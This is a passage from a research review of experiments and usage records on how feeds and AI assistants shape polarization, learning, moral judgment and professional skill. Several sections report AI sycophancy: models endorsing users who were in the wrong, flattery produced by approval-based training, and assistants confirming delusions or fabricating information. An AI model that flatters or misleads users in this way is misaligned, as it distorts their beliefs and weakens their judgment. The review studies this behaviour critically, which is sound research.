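Companies could also choose to rank posts differently. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model identified posts that each expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. These posts made up about 11% of what people saw. For one week, the extension moved them down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

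People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each estimate is quite uncertain, but the two effects are about the same size in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey. Showing people fewer or more hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or shares. Sharing and liking fell a little when hostile posts were moved down the feed, so a larger study might find a small drop.

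*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later, longer trial, altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Its five ranking algorithms used AI to promote content such as compassionate posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. Together they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Trust in other people rose slightly. The two most effective algorithms each reduced polarization by about 0.04 SD. One moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, and the other added news.

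The tested algorithms had little effect on how long people used the platforms. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the algorithms that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. At least one company, X, could apparently have had less hostility and more use, because ranking by engagement had not maximised the time people spent there. Facebook's owners would have had to accept slightly less use, and with hundreds of millions of users, they may consider even 22 seconds a day per person a serious loss.

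The benefits were also modest. The researchers found no effect on knowledge of the news, well-being, empathy for the other side, or support for political violence. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could have produced a result of this size, although earlier experiments found similar results. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that 0.03 SD is a small change and that the short surveys inside people's feeds showed no effect.

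The two trials offer rare evidence on whether effects add up over time. If each week of a calmer feed added 2.1 degrees of warmth, six months would add more than 50. The longer trial found no increase close to that size. The comparison is rough, because the algorithms and measures differed, and the extension in the longer trial could not change what people saw on their phones. Still, the result fits far better with an effect that appears quickly and then levels off than with one that grows every week. Stray and colleagues believe they measured the final level, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That figure comes from industry experience with how people use a platform, and their attitudes might take longer to settle.

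### Effects on a whole society

All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people, but a platform that changes its algorithm changes the feeds of everyone who uses it.

One consequence is that people influence one another. Suppose a calmer feed reduces someone's hostility by 0.03 SD, and that everyone also takes on half of any change in the average hostility of the people around them. If one person gets the calmer feed, the effect is 0.03 SD. If everyone does, the total is

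0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.06 SD.

The figure of one half is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure. The same calculation applies to harm, so an engagement algorithm could make a society more hostile than any comparison between its members would show.

Feeds also affect what politicians, journalists and activists produce. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents. A politician who notices this has a reason to attack opponents more often, and the attacks also reach voters through television, newspapers and chronological feeds. An experiment cannot detect this effect by comparing two feeds, because both contain posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own chronological list. Over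 a long delay, this could be the most important effect, because it influences who rises to power and how they argue.

A third gap concerns people who grew up with feeds. The experiments recruited adults who already used the platforms, many of them for years. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed by age or by how long someone had been on Facebook, but caution that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. Someone who had a feed from the age of ten may have formed habits of attention and argument that three months of a different feed would not change. Researchers could learn more by randomly changing feeds for whole towns or countries and following them for several years, but companies would have to cooperate.

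The effects these experiments miss may be small or harmless. People may learn to ignore angry posts, and news organisations may win readers by being calmer than their rivals. The experiments limit how large the direct effects could be over a few months, but they provide almost no evidence about the size of the effect on a society over a decade.

### From feeds to chatbots

Feeds are a fair guide to how commercial incentives influence AI. Companies trained feeds on what people click and reply to, and they train chatbots partly on which answers users prefer. In both cases the system can learn to give people something they respond to but would not choose on reflection. The British companion trial found a similar gap, with people growing sadder at parting from a chatbot while enjoying it less. A company can also change its AI's influence on millions of people overnight, as Meta did with its feed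 in 2020.

These experiments are a weaker guide to how large that influence will be. A feed can promote an argument only if someone has already made it, whereas a chatbot can write a new one for each user and answer objections. People also usually go to a chatbot with a question, and may take its answer more seriously than a stranger's post. But a feed shows people far more politics. Around half of the posts in the X study were political, while basic income rarely came up in conversations with the covert assistant. That may be one reason X's algorithm moved opinions more than the assistant did, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

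Chatbot users also have fewer chances to come across an objection than people reading a feed, because a chatbot usually answers in a single voice. Even a badly ranked feed contains posts by thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some of them will criticise whatever the algorithm promotes.

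## Experiments on thinking, learning and taking advice with AI

Even a chatbot that promotes no view could affect how people reason, because people can let it reason for them. Researchers have tested this mainly on schoolwork and programming, which have right answers. They have also run experiments on personal advice, where a flattering assistant can change how people judge their own behaviour.

### Handing over thinking and handing over beliefs

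Cognitive offloading means leaving any kind of thinking to a tool, such as remembering a phone number. Belief offloading is a special case, where people hold a belief mainly because an AI endorsed it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* defines a full case as one in which the person also acts on the belief and still relies on it in other situations long after the conversation.

The paper sorts the effects into three orders. First-order effects affect only a single belief, second-order effects change how a person argues and acts, and third-order effects last and spread to other beliefs or other people. In one example, a philosophy student asks an AI to explain Kant and feels that she has understood him by herself. She then repeats the AI's arguments, and her classmates assume they are hers. Eventually she loses confidence that she can construct her own philosophical arguments.

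The argument against a delay depends on third-order effects. The taxonomy describes how these effects could arise but does not estimate how often they do, and most experiments end long before such effects could appear.

### Taking the AI away

People usually do better at a task while AI is helping them. To find out what they can do alone, researchers have to take the AI away.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, pupils had a lesson, practised, and then took an exam without help. During practice, some had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers.

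Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most users of the ordinary chatbot simply asked for the answer. They thought they had learned as much as their classmates, which suggests that people may not notice when AI is hindering their learning.

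The ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time, whereas the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. The trial therefore can't separate the harm of receiving answers from the harm of receiving wrong ones. If wrong answers caused most of the harm, more accurate models would remove most of it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports these harms even when the AI's answers were right. The researchers ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants could use GPT-5 for the first part of a 15-minute session, and in the two experiments on fractions the researchers gave it the correct solutions. They then removed the assistant without warning, and all participants worked on three more problems alone.

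| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could solve that many without knowing fractions. As a result, 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis, but only 74% of the other group did. The next experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI first. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points, or 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

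Practice may explain part of the remaining gap. The comparison group had just worked through 11 fraction problems unaided, while many people with AI had copied the answers. Practice is less likely to explain the reading results, since a few passages can hardly teach an adult to read better. In the reading task, people with AI seem to have tried less hard once it was gone. Wrong answers had no penalty, and some people may have been annoyed at losing the tool. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

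In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers. But the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

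### Programmers and the ability to check AI's work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, whose work is closer to that of AI's builders. The programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them, and half were given an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 SD. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

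The gap was largest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. People need that skill to check code written by AI. The four programmers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are so small that the results only suggest which habits protect learning.

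These trials mostly show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already have. Evidence of skill loss comes mainly from professional records, such as those of doctors. Failing to gain skills matters more in a long delay, because more of the people building AI would have learned to program and argue while using chatbots.

### Longer records, and the MIT study

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, with data on millions of answers from a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares maths problems that chatbots can easily solve with problems they can't, and supervised with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study wasn't randomised, so another change that affected the same kinds of problems could have produced the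 pattern. Still, the results suggest that the harm found in the classroom trials also occurs in ordinary study.

Strong programmers may avoid much of this harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming and can use AI freely, and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds selecting people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. If AI laboratories selected staff in a similar way, a decline among programmers in general might not affect the laboratories. But a programming contest would not show whether someone had stopped thinking for themselves about ethics or politics.

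*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known study in this field but among the weakest. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. It reported weaker connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group and warned of a growing "cognitive debt". Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched between ChatGPT and no tool. Liu and colleagues count the study among the earlier ones limited by small samples. The result is also hard to interpret, because people should be expected to show less brain activity while a chatbot does part of their work, and this wouldn't mean that their brains work less well afterwards.

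### When AI helps people learn

AI can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people working on maths problems to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-hint group. Like the Turkish tutor, these hints left people some of the work to do. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own studies if it refuses to do the work for them.

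Results on critical thinking are mixed. *Search or Chat?* (2026) had people learn about a debated topic with either a chatbot or a search engine, then scored the reasoning in their written justifications. The average scores were almost identical, at 2.82 for the chatbot and 2.85 for the search engine. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore make little difference to people's reasoning, at least in one session. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared for class by reading later designed better lessons than those who prepared with AI, but the AI users finished with a more positive attitude to learning.

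*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no reliable difference in effect between shorter and longer interventions, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. If the effects of AI on learning grew steadily, longer interventions should show larger effects, so the result is mildly reassuring about a delay. But even a long university course is short compared with a childhood.

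Whether AI helps or harms learning seems to depend largely on whether it leaves people something to work out. Companies could make assistants that do this, and some already offer a study mode. But most people in Liu and colleagues' experiment wanted answers, and an assistant trained to please such users will tend to give answers.

### How training on approval produces flattery

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rely too heavily on what users like in the moment. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A rating given straight after a conversation can't show whether the advice was still helping a month later.

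If people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, this training can greatly amplify the preference. In an idealised version of the method:

new odds of a flattering reply = old odds × (odds that raters prefer it)^(1/β)

Here a smaller β lets training move the assistant further from its earlier behaviour. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to give a flattering reply or a frank one, raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1, so the assistant's odds of flattering after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. It now flatters about 98% of the time, although raters chose the frank reply 40% of the time. These numbers are invented. Developers can counteract the effect by penalising flattery, but they have a commercial reason to limit the penalty, because users may prefer a rival assistant that agrees with them.

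### Flattering advice about real conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on moral judgment in everyday use of AI. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

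The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points across three sets of questions, since humans affirmed none of the writers in the Reddit set, for which the researchers had selected posts that readers condemned. Any disagreement with those readers therefore counted as flattery. Cheng and colleagues report similar results using other people's judgments as the baseline.

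The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 was among the newest models tested, so these figures are a poor guide to how often assistants in late 2026 flatter people. The experiments on how flattery affects people are less likely to be out of date.

In two of those experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows the difference that flattery made on scales from 1 to 7.

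| Outcome | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. People rated the flattering replies better, trusted them more, and were more willing to ask the same source again. Some described the flattering AI as objective or honest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not detectably reduce its effect on their judgment.

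The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral adviser. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as morally acceptable and the other to treat it as unacceptable. The 1.04-point difference therefore combines any effect of flattery with any effect of criticism. If the two were equally strong, flattery alone would account for about half a point. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

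It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the real disputes. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot was the one that misled them. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged them, though the users of one forum can be wrong.

These results do not show a change in values, because a person can become surer of having been right in one quarrel without changing any moral principle. They are more worrying for the capacity to deliberate. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which leaves the user with fewer views to weigh. Years of such advice might weaken the habit of asking how a dispute looks from the other side. The three-week trial of affirming chatbots described earlier found no fall in intellectual humility, but three weeks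 may be too short to change a habit.

### Whether people learn which advice to trust

People might gradually learn to discount a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for a wrong answer.

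When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned to tell the reliable AI from the unreliable one. By the last question, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they did not learn to tell the two apart. The unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants were most likely to be persuaded in conversations where the adviser flattered them.

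Participants trusted the AI until they saw it make mistakes. Five questions are too few to show what someone would learn over years, and in real life people can sometimes check an answer elsewhere. But the experiment used questions with definite answers, where a careful person had some chance of spotting a bad argument. Marcoccia and colleagues also used factual questions, and their participants almost stopped answering "I don't know" when wrong AI advice was available. People have even less to check an answer against when the question is moral.

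### The calculator reply

Calculators made most people worse at long division, and few people mind. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that satellite navigation can also weaken people's sense of direction, a trade most drivers seem happy to make. On this view, losing the ability to reason unaided matters little if AI reasons reliably and is always available.

The strength of the reply depends on how reliable the tool is and how often people catch its mistakes. If q is the share of questions the tool gets right, and c is the share of its mistakes that people notice and correct, then:

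final accuracy = q + (1 − q) × c

Suppose relying on the tool makes people worse at checking it, so that c falls from 50% to 10%. Final accuracy then falls by only 0.04 percentage points if the tool is right 99.9% of the time, but by 8 points if it is right 80% of the time. The lower quiz scores among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, especially on debugging, are a reason to think c could fall.

So the reply works well for arithmetic, and for any task where the tool is highly reliable and mistakes are soon found. A crash shows that a program has a fault, and a computer can check every line of a formal proof. Even then, people may need the lost skill to learn another. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, however good the calculator.

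Some people extend the reply to ethics. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* presents the argument that human moral judgment is biased, while an AI can draw on more knowledge and reason consistently without getting tired, so perhaps the AI should decide what is right.

Nobody can measure q for moral questions. If an assistant gave too little weight to the suffering of animals, no crash or failed exam would reveal it. Training an assistant on its users' approval makes this worse, because its mistakes will tend to be ones they like. Strategic questions have answers, but people often learn them too late. A government that takes an AI's advice on when to end a pause makes that decision once, and may discover a mistake only when it can no longer undo it.

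Defenders of the reply can fairly say that humans get no better feedback on ethics than machines do. People's unaided moral judgment may also be unreliable, and an AI's could be better even if nobody could prove it. But people tend to make different mistakes from one another, which gives them a chance to find errors by arguing. If most of them rely on the same few assistants, they will make the same mistakes and have less reason to argue.

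Some objections apply even to a perfectly reliable AI. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that judges, doctors and citizens owe other people a human decision, and that handing that decision to AI degrades the dignity of everyone involved. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reject this. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) warns that AI gives people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The paper also argues that language models only continue patterns in text, which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent original mathematics. The warning doesn't depend on that claim, since a person can accept a correct answer without understanding it.

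During a training freeze, models' weaknesses would stay much the same, so people could learn where the models go wrong. Under a slowdown, each new model would make different mistakes, and some of that learning would go out of date. But in either case, people could learn only from the mistakes they discover, and they may never discover their mistakes about what to value.

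## Records of real use: conversations, language, science and professional skill

Records of ordinary AI use cover far more people than experiments do, and some span many years. But the people in them chose how to use AI, so each pattern could have explanations other than the effect of AI.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgments away from the values they really hold, or leads them to act against those values.

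Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure someone who cares most about wildlife into putting economic needs first, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express the person's view, which distorts an action.

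A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgments, it meant that the user systematically left moral judgment to Claude, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

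| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. In software development, the most common use, the figure was below 1%.

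The severe rates are so low that small labelling errors could change them a lot. If the model wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the cases labelled severe. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but that figure would include conversations that the model called severe and the human called moderate. Anthropic acknowledges that labelling errors are hard to catch in this kind of research because privacy rules stop anyone from reading the underlying conversations.

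The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had really happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. This is only weak evidence that Claude doesn't change people's values, because someone whose values had changed would probably agree with the new ones and wouldn't complain.

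In most of these conversations, Claude gave confident verdicts because users asked for them. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and seldom questioned the answer. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and it rarely made things up.

### Ratings, trends and repeated use

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but users who had taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

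Users who bother to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so differences between topics don't explain the result. They also tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which replies people prefer. Using it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 difficult prompts did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. So training on approval may amplify this problem less than the high ratings suggest, at least when developers also train for honesty.

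Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released new models, which may have contributed. Users may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report as models made fewer basic mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. People may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too.

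The effect of these conversations over a long delay depends partly on whether the same few people have most of them. Someone who talks to Claude five times a week would have 2,600 conversations in ten years. If each had the same 1 in 2,100 chance of severe potential for distorting value judgments, about 71% of such users would have at least one. If a small group of people repeatedly ask Claude for moral verdicts, most users would have none and people in that group might have hundreds. The second case seems more likely, since Anthropic reports that the pattern usually involves users who repeatedly seek guidance. But the study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show how concentrated they are.

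### How often people ask about politics and morality

In the basic income experiment, a covert persuader had few chances to raise its subject. Political conversations are also uncommon in Anthropic's records of ordinary use. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September. Of these, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 25 conversations (about 0.01%).

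The share depends heavily on what counts as political. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category, politics and public records, and found that it made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Most produced an explanation or analysis, as did most election conversations in Anthropic's 2024 data. Even without a recommendation, a one-sided explanation can change someone's vote.

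Elections lead people to talk to AI about politics more. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have few other sources of information about these contests, so a bias shared by the main assistants might have more influence there than in a presidential race.

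People ask assistants for moral verdicts far more often than they ask how to vote. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgments made up about 0.5% of the December sample, roughly fifty times the share that asked for a voting recommendation. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different dates and only one was limited to Americans. Still, if assistants change people's values, they may do so mainly through advice about partners, relatives and colleagues.

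Most users keep some control over what they delegate. Researchers at Stanford University, using data from Anthropic, found that over half of conversations with Claude involved a task that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its work instead of copying it. These figures describe Claude's users, who may differ from people who use other assistants.

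### AI's favourite words in writing and speech

Language provides a longer record of AI's influence, because researchers can compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They found that words chatbots use unusually often, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common. They estimated from the size of the increase that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

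The Covid-19 pandemic also changed scientists' vocabulary, but it mostly added nouns for new subjects, whereas the words that spread after ChatGPT were mainly verbs and adjectives that suit any subject. The most likely explanation is that scientists let chatbots edit their wording, which is different from adopting the chatbots' ideas.

Speech is more informative, because people usually choose their spoken words themselves. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. A later version of the study found a similar change in podcasts. Some speakers may have read from scripts that AI helped write, although that is less likely in an unscripted podcast. Others may have picked up the words from colleagues who had never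 used a chatbot, which would mean that AI's influence had spread beyond its users.

Saying "delve" more often does no harm, but the finding matters because moral vocabulary could spread in the same way. If assistants often describe difficult relatives as "toxic", people might start to use that category without hearing an argument for it. Researchers could look for such changes in the same recordings, but they would have to separate AI's influence from that of therapists, television and social media, which popularised many of these words before chatbots did.

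### Better individual ideas, fewer different ones

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a consistent finding in studies of academic writing, professional communication and visual art. The best evidence comes from experiments. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Because the researchers chose at random who was offered ideas, AI caused both effects. However, the writers had only one model to consult, and a population using many models might produce more varied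 stories.

A small example shows why this can leave a group worse off. Suppose ten research teams are looking for a treatment for a disease. Without AI, each team tries a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Now suppose an AI adviser recommends the same approach to every team, and it has a 20% chance of working. Each team's chance has doubled, so each is right to take the advice. But the chance that anyone finds a treatment has fallen to 20%, because all ten teams succeed or fail together. To do as well as before, the teams would need to divide themselves among at least five approaches that each have a 20% chance of working.

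By the same reasoning, people are less likely to find their society's moral errors if they all consult the same adviser.

Ghafouri argues that some loss of variety could help. AI explains different fields in the same plain style, which may make it easier for a biologist to borrow an idea from economics. Variety within each field would then fall while new combinations between fields increased. He thinks this would happen only if people question and rework what AI gives them instead of accepting it. The argument is plausible for science but has not been tested directly.

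People may also argue less in public if they can get answers in private. Ghafouri cites a study that found activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Many of the lost questions may have been simple ones that nobody needed to see. But strangers can correct a public answer and anyone with the same problem can read it, while a mistake in a private conversation usually goes unnoticed.

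### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the largest study of narrowing, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other research, and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

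Much of the gap in output probably comes from who adopts AI. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories are likely to try new tools first, and would have published more anyway. That explanation fits the narrowing of topics less well, but there are others. AI methods have needed large datasets, so scientists may have used them mostly on topics where such data existed. Papers that use AI also share technical vocabulary, so software that compares texts could rate their topics as more similar than they are.

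Narrower research among AI users also does not prove that science as a whole has narrowed, since other scientists could have moved into the neglected topics. But if AI users win most of the citations and senior posts, younger scientists will have a reason to follow them.

The study is a limited guide to a delay that starts now because its data go back to 1980 and include many older kinds of machine learning, which scientists built to find patterns in particular datasets. Today's general-purpose models can work on questions with little data, so they might widen the range of topics scientists study, but they might also narrow it further if thousands of scientists ask the same few models what to study next.

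### Doctors who work with AI

The laboratory studies described earlier mostly found that people using AI failed to learn new skills. Medicine provides some evidence that experts can lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others.

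The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The uncertainty range for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

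If lost skill explains the fall, the doctors lost it remarkably fast. But the clinics were also busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved before without it. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so something besides the loss of unaided skill may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. The doctors may also have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

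A better study would also have tracked detection over the same months at similar clinics that never introduced AI. It would have tested whether detection recovers after a few weeks without AI, too. A skill that returns quickly is a much smaller concern during a delay than one that doctors have to relearn from scratch.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Upol Ehsan, Samir Passi and colleagues followed cancer specialists for a year. According to Denton and colleagues' summary, AI made the specialists more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust", a dulling of expert judgment that people may not notice while their results still look good.

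That is closer to the concern about AI's builders than the colonoscopy result is, because it involves judgment as well as perception. It is also harder to measure. Specialists who say their intuition has faded may be right, or a year of comparing it with a machine's suggestions may have made them more aware of its limits. Heavier workloads and new procedures could produce the same feeling. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the unaided decisions of these specialists, and of similar specialists who worked without AI, at the start and end of the year.

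### Comparing heavy and light users over time

The most direct record of changing values would come from surveying the same people every year about trust, reasoning and moral questions, and recording how much they use AI. Researchers don't appear to have used such a survey to separate the effects of AI from the differences between heavy users and other people.

Most existing surveys question people only once. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those who had more confidence in AI for a task reported thinking less critically about it. These are self-reports, and people may be most confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The year-long survey of Character.AI users questioned people twice, but mainly about their social lives and wellbeing.

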